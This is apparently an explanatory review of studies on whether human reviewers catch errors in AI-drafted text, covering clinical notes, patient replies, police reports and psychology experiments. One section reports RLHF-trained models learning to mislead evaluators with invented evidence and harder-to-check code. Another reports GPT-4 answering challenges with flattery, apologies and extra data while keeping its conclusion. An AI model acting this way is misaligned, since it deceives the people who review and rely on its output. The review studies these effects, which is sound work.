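Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29 percent. Individual reviewers varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing that discusses the trial. The next table shows how many major errors each group found after the training.

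| | No training | Workshop | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 of 9 | 2.96 of 9 | 3.14 of 9 |
| Third paper | 2.71 of 9 | 3.18 of 9 | 3.37 of 9 |

Training helped reviewers find almost one more major error on the second paper, raising the catch rate from 24 percent to between 33 and 35 percent. On the third paper, the gap between trained and untrained reviewers was smaller and not statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for reviewers' first results and for multiple comparisons. All three groups found more errors than before, but the untrained group improved the most. The third paper may have been easier, so the trial doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

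Even the trained reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors, despite spending an average of nearly two hours on each review. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports the review time. This meta-analysis pooled the trial with three others and found that training had no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports. This result concerns overall quality, so it does not rule out a small gain in the number of errors caught.

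These reviewers were much better at rejecting bad papers than at listing their errors. On the second paper, 76 percent of untrained reviewers recommended rejection, although they reported fewer than a quarter of the major errors. Reviewers most often reported a biased method of assigning participants to groups. Over 60 percent of those who recommended rejection mentioned this error, compared with under 40 percent of those who did not recommend rejection.

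Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had enough to justify rejecting the paper, so the catch rates could understate what reviewers noticed. One fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, but a doctor checking an AI-drafted reply usually intends to correct it and send it, so any error she doesn't correct reaches the patient.

The trials also differ from reviews of AI drafts in other ways. The planted errors were mostly flaws in how a study was designed or reported, and reviewers had no patient files or raw data to check. Schroter and colleagues did not pay the reviewers and told them the papers were part of a study, which may have reduced their effort. Some reviewers found through literature searches that the papers came from published articles. A few then assumed the papers were good, while others realised someone had tampered with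 them and looked harder.

Neither trial gives a false-flag rate, so sensitivity (d′) can't be calculated. The trials do show that experts can miss most of the serious errors in a professional-looking, human-written text.

### Doctors checking replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages. As PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes, they recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts, edited the drafts as needed and "sent" them in a simulation. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

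- a misspelled medication name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Physicians missed 66.6 percent of the faulty drafts on average. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician addressed all four. If a physician had a one in three chance of catching each error, independently of the others, the chance of catching all four would be about 1 in 80.

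The reported figures are slightly inconsistent, but not by enough to affect the conclusion. Medical Economics reports that five of the 20 physicians flagged the missed ketoacidosis, which means 15 did not. If at least 13 missed each of the other errors, the average miss rate should be at least 67.5 percent.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the message and left the error in place. They may have adjusted the tone, added an instruction or fixed something else. A hospital that counts edits to check whether its doctors are reviewing drafts would record these as successful reviews.

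Catching the four errors also required different abilities. A doctor who knows the drug can recognise that its name is misspelled. She has to know the current guidance to catch the outdated vaccination advice, because the patient's message probably contains nothing that contradicts the draft. The ketoacidosis case is closest to an unsupported conclusion. The message described textbook signs of the condition, but the draft offered generic advice about stomach viruses. To notice the error, the doctor has to diagnose the patient from the message while reading a fluent reply that suggests a different diagnosis.

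Most physicians still thought well of the drafts after the task. Of the 20 physicians, 19 called the drafts helpful, 18 called them trustworthy, 15 considered them safe to use and 14 agreed that they were accurate, according to PcMED Project. At least four therefore said they trusted the drafts but did not agree that they were accurate, perhaps because they were confident that they could correct any errors.

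Biro and colleagues suggest several reasons for the misses. Doctors may rely too heavily on automated advice, read a draft as agreeing with what they already think, or stop considering other diagnoses once they have seen a plausible one. Fatigue could also make them less careful. They add that the doctors may have become less vigilant as they went along because most drafts were sound.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. It had no comparison group that reviewed the same replies under a human author's name, or that wrote replies without a draft. Some of the physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even if they had written their replies from scratch. The peer reviewers' catch rates of 25 to 35 percent were about as low, although their task was so different that the similarity may be a coincidence. The study is good evidence that doctors can miss dangerous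 errors in AI drafts, but it does not show how many of the misses the AI caused.

Its share of faulty drafts, four in 18 (22 percent), may also be higher than doctors see in practice. Estimates of the real share vary widely. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted patient messages. In one, which used 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients, about 7 percent of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. In another, urologists judged 47 percent of GPT-3.5's answers acceptable. Both models are several generations old.

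If 7 percent of drafts were dangerous and doctors corrected one-third of those, four or five of every 100 drafts would reach patients with dangerous errors. This estimate assumes that doctors use every draft, but in several of the live systems that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors used only 12 to 20 percent. It also assumes that doctors catch dangerous errors at the same rate as other errors, and the ketoacidosis result gives little reason to expect a higher rate.

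### Emergency doctors removing an invented procedure

A study from a hospital in Seoul, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), had a much more encouraging result. The researchers tested a small language model that drafts discharge notes, which record what happened to a patient in the emergency department and what should happen next. Six emergency physicians first wrote notes by hand for 50 cases. After an hour's break, they edited an AI draft for each of the same cases, in a different order.

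The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one with invented content, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this, and the least experienced left it in. The physicians took a median of 32 seconds per note with a draft, compared with 69.5 seconds by hand.

| | Patient messages | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 20 primary care physicians | 6 emergency physicians |
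| Drafts per reviewer | 18 | 50 |
| Errors used to measure catches | 4 | 1 |
| Type of error | Wrong drug name, outdated advice, two missed emergencies | Procedures that nobody performed |
| Earlier contact with the case | None, since the messages were fictitious | Had written their own note |
| Result | About a third of errors caught | 5 of 6 physicians caught the error |

The sample is too small to establish that the emergency doctors were better reviewers. Five of the six caught the error, which gives an exact 95 percent confidence interval of 36 to nearly 100 percent for the catch rate. In the patient-message study, physicians caught each error at most 35 percent of the time, so the true rates could be close. The interval also accounts only for the small number of physicians, not for differences between errors. All six were tested on the same error, and most might have missed a different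 invented detail.

If the difference is real, knowledge of the case probably explains much of it. Each physician had already read the case and decided what belonged in the note, so a splint that was absent from their own version would have stood out. The physicians in the patient-message study had no version of their own to compare with the draft, and a plausible reply could shape their view of the case from the start.

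The type of error probably mattered as well. Confirming that a detail is invented normally means searching the whole record, but these physicians had gone through it recently, and an emergency visit produces a shorter record than a long hospital stay. They could also reject the splint without making a new medical judgment. Catching the missed ketoacidosis required a diagnosis, so it was more like the hard medical questions on which Recchia and colleagues' clinician missed most of the flawed answers.

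The number of drafts and the rarity of errors do not explain the emergency physicians' better result. They had more drafts to review than the primary care physicians did, and only one in 50 contained an invention. If a long run of sound drafts makes reviewers less vigilant, the emergency physicians should have done worse, though a single error is hardly enough to test that theory.

Song and colleagues found six drafts that left something out, and checked whether the physicians' handwritten notes had included the missing items. In 21 of 36 notes, the physicians had left out the same item, which the researchers took as a sign that it was not critical. The researchers did not report whether physicians restored the items when editing the drafts, so the study gives no catch rate for omissions, which were more common than inventions.

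Editing also lowered the drafts' scores for correctness and completeness. Three independent emergency physicians rated every note from 1 to 5 without knowing how it had been written. Correctness averaged 4.45 for the unedited drafts, 4.38 for the edited ones and 4.20 for the handwritten notes. Completeness fell from 4.34 to 4.23 with editing, while conciseness rose from 3.98 to 4.23. The physicians who removed the splint may therefore also have cut sound material, which is the equivalent of a false flag.

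These differences are small, and the raters agreed poorly on correctness. They had also seen each of the 50 drafts six times. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, editing improved conciseness but did not significantly change the other scores. One successful correction does not show that review made the notes more accurate overall.

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a 2026 study at the Yale School of Medicine in which first-year medical students also wrote their own clinical notes first, then revised them using AI-generated drafts. The quality of their notes generally held up, even though the AI drafts often omitted important details such as how long symptoms had lasted. Two thirds of the students called the AI notes helpful as a first draft, and 21 percent thought the tool might make it harder for them to learn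 to write a good note.

This is consistent with the idea that writing first protects against errors in a draft. A student who had already recorded how long a symptom lasted could keep that detail, whether or not she noticed that the AI note left it out. But stable quality doesn't show how many errors the students caught, because they could have kept some errors and improved other parts of their notes by the same amount.

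A direct test would give two groups of doctors the same drafts with the same planted errors and have only one group write its own notes first. If that group caught far more errors, it would be strong evidence that writing notes first helps doctors catch them. But AI drafts save time mainly by sparing doctors the writing, so requiring notes first would undo much of that benefit. The Seoul physicians edited quickly, but they had already spent time on the handwritten version. A doctor who examined the patient has some of the same advantage without writing anything, but a colleague who signs the note for her does not.

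### Police supervisors rating reports blind

Police supervisors usually approve reports about events they did not witness. Adams et al. (2026) studied how they judge reports written with Draft One, Axon's tool for drafting reports from body-camera transcripts. The 92 reviewers held the rank of sergeant or above and had been responsible for approving reports for 21.8 years on average. They made 354 evaluations of 80 reports from an earlier trial that randomised whether officers used the tool. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, officers had written 20 of the 80 reports with AI assistance.

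The reviewers did not know which reports were AI-assisted, and their guesses were no better than chance (AUC 0.50).

They also rated the quality of each report. The overall scores did not differ reliably, but the AI-assisted reports scored significantly lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). Adams, in comments that the ACLU published, described the effect as a drop from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. If the ratings follow two bell curves of equal width, the drop is about 0.36 standard deviations, and an AI-assisted report would score lower on accuracy than an unassisted one about 60 percent of the time. The reviewers' accuracy scores therefore separated the two kinds of report slightly better than their guesses about authorship did.

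The evidence for this difference is only moderate. Accuracy was one of six dimensions, and running six tests raises the risk that one will fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.008. Adams et al. also note that the AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six dimensions. But the same people scored the same reports, and a reviewer who dislikes a report is likely to mark it down on several dimensions at once. The probability that all six differences would point the same way by chance, whether lower or higher, is therefore greater than the roughly 3 percent expected from six separate coin flips.

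Experienced officers approved the report in about 22 percent of evaluations, whether it was AI-assisted or conventional. Adams et al. say this matches earlier estimates of how often supervisors approve a report on the first attempt. The true approval rates for the two kinds of report could still differ. If about a quarter of the evaluations were of AI-assisted reports, the margin of error on the difference is around ten percentage points, and somewhat wider after accounting for repeated ratings by the same people.

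Reviewers rated the text of the reports, but Adams et al. planted no errors in it and had no list of true errors to compare with the ratings. A low accuracy score shows that a reviewer suspected a problem, perhaps because a sequence of events seemed implausible or a detail seemed out of place, but not that the report was inaccurate. Approval doesn't show that the reviewer missed something, because the report may have been sound. The trial therefore can't be used to calculate how often reviewers caught errors or how often they flagged accurate reports.

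It is unclear what made the reviewers suspicious. Complex writing might have made the AI-assisted reports sound less like first-hand accounts, but this is not a likely explanation. Text analysis showed that these reports were more complex and harder to read, yet the reviewers' ratings did not vary with measured complexity. The reviewers may have noticed gaps, since the tool works from a transcript and has no access to anything the officer saw but did not mention aloud.

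The ACLU and Adams et al. draw different lessons from these results. The ACLU, which opposes AI-drafted police reports, had worried that the reports' authoritative tone would make them seem better than human-written ones. It concludes that "whoever might be fooled by AI 'quality,' experienced police managers are not". On this reading, the lower accuracy scores reflect the reviewers' professional judgment, and the evidence is stronger because the reviewers did not know which reports were drafted with AI.

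Adams et al. consider it unimportant that supervisors cannot recognise AI writing, because nobody asks them to. They are more worried that supervisors rate the AI-assisted reports as less complete "yet approve them anyway", when the tool's design guarantees that something will be missing. In their view, supervisors' standards for quality fail because they give no weight to needless complexity and do not catch missing information.

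The approval figures support Adams et al. on one point, since they show no sign that any doubts reviewers had about AI-assisted reports made them less willing to approve. A prosecutor who receives the report sees the approval but not the accuracy score. A modest difference in average ratings is also not enough to support the ACLU's conclusion, because a manager can mark a report down slightly and still believe a false statement in it.

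The supervisors declined to approve about 78 percent of the AI-assisted reports, so "approve them anyway" makes them sound more lenient than they were. They may have refused some reports because of the gaps that concern Adams et al., and others for reasons that applied equally to the conventional reports. Without known errors in the reports, we can't tell whether the supervisors returned the right ones.

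Other evaluations of police drafting tools have the same limitation. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper by the developers of a different system, describes a double-blind comparison in which 24 experts assessed 113 pairs of reports written with and without the system's help. They judged qualities such as completeness, neutrality, terminology and coherence. Officers who used the system rated its drafts 4.46 out of 5 on average. These ratings can show whether readers like the reports, but a neutral and coherent report can still describe something that did not happen.

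### What a supervisor can check, and what happens to the first draft

The body-camera recording is usually the most useful part of the record for a supervisor checking whether a police report is supported, but watching it can take as long as the incident did. The transcript is quicker to read but is a poor check on its own, because the draft is based on it. If the software transcribed a word wrongly, the report will match the transcript, and the supervisor can find the mistake only by checking the recording.

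Some facts that belong in a police report exist only in the officer's memory. For example, an officer might notice a broken lock before entering a house but say nothing about it. The lock won't be in the transcript, and it may be outside the camera's view. If the AI draft omits the lock or says the door was undamaged, the officer can correct it, but a supervisor would have no way of knowing about the error unless the officer pointed it out.

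This makes the officer the more important reviewer. The officer was present and can compare the draft with a first-hand memory, much as the emergency physicians could draw on their knowledge of their cases. Draft One relies on this comparison. According to the EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group), officers must sign an acknowledgement that they have reviewed the report and made it consistent with their recollection. But unlike the Seoul physicians, they do not have to write their own version first. The ACLU warns that reading an AI account can contaminate an officer's memory, which would then be less useful for finding errors in the draft.

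Supervisors who cannot check every fact can still question how well a report explains what happened. Police1, a news site for police officers, gives the example of a sergeant who returns a well-written report because it doesn't explain events well enough for a court. It recommends that officers stand behind every word and that supervisors take equal responsibility for approving the report. Even an experienced supervisor cannot fully meet that standard with only the finished report.

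According to the EFF, officers using Draft One copy its text into their report, and the AI's original draft disappears when they close the window. An auditor therefore cannot tell later which sentences the AI wrote, which ones the officer added, or whether the officer changed anything.

Two US states have passed laws on AI-assisted reports. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on the report and the officer's certification that they checked it for accuracy. California's governor signed SB 524 in October 2025, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*. That law also requires disclosure. The EFF explains that departments must also keep the first draft so that judges, defence lawyers and auditors can compare it with the final report.

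A saved draft is useful evidence, but researchers need to compare both it and the final report with the recording. Comparing only the two versions would reveal an invented statement that an officer deleted, but one left in would look the same as a supported statement. The patient-message study showed that people can edit a draft and leave its most serious error untouched. With the recording, researchers could identify unsupported statements in the first drafts and count how many of them officers removed. That would give a catch rate for real police reports, which supervisors' ratings cannot provide.

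### Researchers judging AI papers on their own questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents produce two papers on research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. Those researchers, who knew the subject unusually well, reviewed both papers and rejected them.

Like the emergency physicians, these reviewers had done the work themselves before reading the AI's version. They knew which explanations they had considered and what evidence an answer would need, so a polished argument was less likely to shape their expectations. Few reviewers of AI drafts know the record this well, and those who do may have little need for a draft.

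Two rejections cannot establish a catch rate. The authors might have been critical of any paper on their own question, and a paper can be rejected for reasons other than an unsupported conclusion, such as a weak experiment or a trivial result. Rejecting a paper is also easier than finding everything wrong with it. Most of the *BMJ* reviewers also recommended rejection, though they had reported fewer than a third of the major errors.

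## Experiments on fluent wording, rare errors and tired reviewers

Doctors missed most of the errors in fluent AI-drafted replies, but peer reviewers missed about as many in papers written by people, and it isn't clear that good writing caused either result. Readers might skim a smooth text and see what they expect to see, or take a confident tone as a sign that the writer knows the subject. Polish may also have no effect, and reviewers may miss errors because well-written drafts contain fewer and subtler ones. Slower reading would help against skimming, and more cautious wording against misplaced trust, but neither would do much about errors that are hard to see.

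### Readers who know better

In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Participants read the question aloud before answering and could say that something was wrong with it. About four in five answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

The wrong name has to fit the topic to go unnoticed. Almost everyone notices the error if the question is about Nixon's ark, but Moses is easier to miss because he is another biblical figure with a story involving water. Many errors in AI drafts fit their surroundings in the same way. Most of the unsupported numbers in the AI-written papers described earlier were real values from the wrong place.

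In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (2008), Hyunjin Song and Schwarz varied how easy the question was to read, which the original experiment had not done. In a clear font, 88 percent of participants missed the error, compared with 53 percent in a font that was hard to read. This suggests that ease of reading can lower the catch rate, but the experiment was small. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled 17 experiments in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* and found no support for a similar claim, that difficult fonts help people solve reasoning puzzles.

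Readers can also miss contradictions even when they are looking for them. In *The Illusion of Knowing* (1982), Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein gave people short texts in which two adjacent sentences contradicted each other. They told the readers to look for contradictions and asked how well they had understood each text. Readers often missed the contradiction and still rated their understanding as high. A reviewer's feeling that they understood a report is therefore poor evidence that the report makes sense.

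These readers could find the error using only the text in front of them. A reviewer of an AI draft usually has to connect a sentence with a line in another document, which should be harder. The experiment shows that people read shallowly, but it doesn't show that polish is the cause, because its texts were no more polished than ordinary prose.

### Assertive wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone. Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the model to sound cautious or assertive, or to use simple or complex language, though some outputs had no such instruction. Crowdworkers then marked errors in 1,500 outputs. The researchers carefully checked about 300 of these themselves to estimate the true error rates.

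An output was "unfaithful" if it changed or misrepresented information in the request (including the article, for summaries). This category is the closest to an unsupported statement. The table shows the percentage of outputs, excluding refusals, in which each group reported an error.

| Style | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Unfaithful, crowdworkers | Unfaithful, researchers |
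|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Crowdworkers reported factual errors three times as often in the cautious outputs as in the assertive ones, although the researchers found half as many in the cautious outputs. Dividing the crowdworkers' rate by the researchers' gives a rough upper limit on the share of errors the crowdworkers caught, since some of their reports may have been wrong. For unfaithful outputs, that limit is 58 percent with cautious wording, 33 percent with no instruction on wording and 13 percent with assertive wording.

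Complex language made no such difference, with ceilings of 24 percent for complex outputs and 25 percent for simple ones. In the more recent police trial, supervisors' ratings also did not vary with the complexity of the report. Confident wording therefore seems to matter more than complex wording.

The exact ceilings are uncertain. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each style, so the error rates they found could easily be off by several percentage points. They were also testing their own hypothesis. Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may have made their errors easier to find.

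The crowdworkers were supposed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they probably spent less than three minutes on each pair of outputs, since they were paid 60 pence per pair and earned a median of over £13 an hour. A professional with more time might rely less on tone.

It is also unclear whether the crowdworkers took a confident tone as a sign of knowledge or simply liked the assertive outputs more. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, and a poor first impression seemed to affect unrelated judgments. When Hosking and colleagues showed participants an output written for a different request, participants marked it as less factually accurate, even though a mismatch with the request doesn't make a statement false.

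### Models trained to win approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use human ratings to train a second model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people approve of convincing errors, this training could make the language model's errors more convincing.

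In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how people judged the same small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a reading task, 35 evaluators saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked and could run their own tests. Evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging.

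The reading task used two versions of the reward, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general ratings of chatbot answers. For programming, the researchers imitated human approval by rewarding any program that passed two simple tests. The catch rates below are calculated from the published rates at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Catch rate before | Catch rate after | Misjudged outputs before | Misjudged outputs after |
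|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 59% | 35% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general ratings | 53% | 30% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 70% | 52% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training on judgments of similar arguments, evaluators did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The programming results suggest that training reduced evaluators' sensitivity to errors, rather than changing their flagging threshold so that they approved more of everything, including correct outputs. Approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and misjudgments by 14.4, while the share of correct programs barely changed. If that share did not change at all, nearly all the added approvals went to programs that did not work.

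Reduced effort by evaluators doesn't explain the drop. In the reading task they used the full three minutes with both versions, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540). Tone isn't the whole explanation either, because the errors themselves changed. Before training, a model might argue for one answer at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

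These results are at least as much evidence of subtler errors as of misleading confidence. They also depend on what the training rewards, since the models' wrong answers misled people far less often when Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct.

The time limit probably increased misses in the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, which few people can read in three minutes. Evaluators had the passage but little time to search it, so a selective quotation could badly mislead them. Like the experiment on tone, this one used models from 2023, and the size of the effect may differ for current systems.

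### Asking the chatbot to defend its answer

A reviewer who has doubts about a draft can question the AI system that wrote it. Randazzo and colleagues studied this in a working paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. They asked consultants at Boston Consulting Group to use GPT-4 to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The study involved 244 consultants, according to *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026). Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes the 72 who tried to validate GPT-4's output. Their conversations contained 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person.

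When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually produced more statistics and analysis to support it. When questioned further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of effort, but kept the same conclusion. If the consultant persisted, its replies combined claims of credibility with more arguments and a friendlier tone. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that so much unrequested data could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their own judgment.

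Reviewers can mistake an apology for a correction. For example, GPT-4 might generate an apology for a small mistake and show its calculations again without changing the recommendation based on them. The reviewer would then have more text to check, but would be more inclined to think someone had already checked it.

The transcripts are good evidence of what GPT-4 wrote when people challenged it, but they do not give a catch rate. A consultant who kept the recommendation may have given in to persuasion or received a good answer. GPT-4 is also an old model, and other models may abandon correct answers too quickly when challenged. Whether a model defends its answer or abandons it, the reply is more AI text and not part of the record. Walsh reports advice to check facts outside the chat, which is sensible.

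### The Wharton study behind "AI writes, humans review"

In March 2026, *Wharton Study Finds 'AI Writes, Humans Review' Model Failing* (gentic.news, 2026) reported that human review of AI drafts was failing in businesses because reviewers were overloaded, lacked expertise and trusted AI too much. The article is labelled AI-generated and names no paper. A day earlier, the same site had published Smith's *Wharton Study* (2026), which uses the same framing and gives figures that match a January preprint by two Wharton researchers. That preprint is very probably the source of both articles.

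In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Most participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o with hidden instructions, which gave either the correct answer or the tempting one with a short, confident explanation. The experiment did not study businesses or people reviewing drafts.

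In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when its answer was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 65.3 to 77.0 percent, though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Smith reports that participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time. This figure covers only the 238 people with chatbot access in the first experiment, and only the puzzles on which they chose to consult it. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, so they followed a wrong answer on roughly 42 percent of the puzzles for which the chatbot would have given one.

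Rejecting a wrong answer is like catching an error, and rejecting a correct one is like raising a false flag. The next table uses the published rates for puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. The d′ and c values calculated from those rates are approximate, because the rates combine many people and puzzles.

| Condition | Catch rate | False-flag rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 20% | 7% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
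| Experiment 2, no time limit | 25% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 28% | 33% | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Experiment 3, no reward | 20% | 12% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 42% | 8% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

In the third experiment, some participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The incentives and feedback together doubled the catch rate and slightly lowered the false-flag rate, so these participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. This suggests that many people who accepted wrong answers could have noticed the problem if they had thought harder.

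But rewards and feedback did not stop wrong answers from hurting performance. On one puzzle, participants with rewards and feedback had a success rate of 64.2 percent without the chatbot and 45.5 percent when the chatbot was wrong. That 19-point gap was, if anything, larger than the 12-point gap among participants without rewards (42.4 against 30.7 percent). The experiment also can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the feedback. This matters because a doctor signing a note has reasons to be careful but doesn't find out right away whether she missed something.

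Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI answers uncritically. In their experiments, people often accepted a wrong answer when it came with a plausible explanation. The experiments did not compare confident answers with hesitant ones, so they don't show how much the wording contributes. Participants also had no record to check the answers against. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a puzzle may have less reason to doubt the answer than someone whose job is to review it.

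### When errors become rare

As drafts improve, reviewers see fewer errors, which could make them miss a larger share of those that remain. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. This increase in misses as targets become rarer is called the *prevalence effect*. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people also made fewer false alarms when targets were rare, which indicates that the extra misses came more from reluctance to report a target than from a reduced ability to detect one.

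A higher threshold can be reasonable. If p is the share of statements that are unsupported, the threshold with the lowest expected cost in the signal detection model is

c = (1 / d′) × ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false flag / cost of a miss)]

For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 who considers misses and false flags equally bad, the best threshold catches about 24 percent of unsupported statements if 10 percent of all statements are unsupported. If only 1 percent are unsupported, the best threshold catches only about 1 percent of them, because a looser one would add more false flags than catches. If the reviewer instead considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false flag, the best threshold at that 1 percent rate catches about 77 percent of unsupported statements but also flags 23 percent of sound ones. A hospital that wants doctors to catch rare, dangerous errors therefore has to accept many unnecessary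 checks.

Researchers have also tested the effect of prevalence in text, with mixed results. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock had people handle 300 emails in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 percent of the emails, and they were significantly more likely to succeed at 1 percent, the same pattern as with the luggage images.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found something close to the opposite in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*. Participants read research proposals and decided which were unethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have accepted before.

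Feedback may explain the difference. *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, by Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), found that people judging simple images became more reluctant to report rare targets when told whether each answer was right, and more willing to report them when not told. Reviewers of AI drafts seldom learn what they missed, so they might flag more borderline wording as clear errors disappear. None of these experiments asked people to compare a text with a record, so it is uncertain whether reviewers would become more or less strict.

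Even if the prevalence effect applies in full, better drafts should leave fewer errors after review. If the miss rates from the luggage experiment hold for statements in reports, 1,000 statements with 100 unsupported ones would still contain 16 after review, and 1,000 with 10 unsupported ones would contain three. If reviewers still missed only 16 percent when errors were rare, one or two of those 10 would remain. The drop from 16 to three would come from the better drafts, because reviewers would catch a smaller share of the errors in them.

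If the prevalence effect makes doctors less likely to flag errors when errors are rarer, their catch rate in ordinary work could be even lower than in tests with many planted errors, such as the patient-message study.

### Long sessions

Reviewers also get tired. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, who used separate sliders to rate whether a person or a machine had written each news fragment and whether the news was legitimate or fake. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments, then declined after about 30, as participants increasingly chose "fake".

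The evidence for the decline is thin. It comes from a moving average, and the researchers report no statistical test. Their sample figures also conflict. They say each participant judged at least five fragments, with a median of 12, but 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people average only 2.2 each. If both totals are right and everyone judged at least one fragment, at most 43 people could have judged 30, and people who continue that long are probably unusual.

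Participants judged the authorship and authenticity of fragments and had no record to check them against. Comparing a clinical note with a chart is a different task, and reviewers doing it might tire before or after 30 items.

If the decline is real, it is surprising because these readers became more suspicious, whereas the usual worry is that tired reviewers approve everything. In a review, more suspicious readers would flag more sound statements and possibly more unsupported ones too, so their catch rate could rise while their judgment got worse. To test whether fatigue causes missed errors, as Biro and colleagues suggested, researchers would need to place unsupported statements at random points in a long session and count false flags as well as catches.

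## Experiments on what citations do to readers' trust

The people who followed a chatbot's wrong answers to reasoning puzzles had nothing to check those answers against. A citation gives readers a source to check, but they can also take it as a sign that someone has already checked the statement. In that case, the citation makes an unsupported statement more convincing.

### From a citation to a caught error

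Suppose that the report on bed alarms has a footnote to the manufacturer's manual after the sentence "The manufacturer's manual documents the alarm's effect on falls". To catch the error, a reviewer has to:

1. notice the citation
2. open the manual
3. find the passage that is supposed to support the sentence
4. compare the passage with the sentence
5. act on the mismatch by correcting or deleting the sentence

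A reviewer who gets through each step four times in five will catch only about a third of such errors, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 327 of the 3,481 AI answers that Google gave to medical questions cited no source. Answers to longer, more complex and riskier questions were the most likely to lack one. A supporting passage is hardest to find when none exists, as in the manual, and the reviewer may settle for a page that is about the alarm but doesn't support the claim.

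### Relevant and random citations

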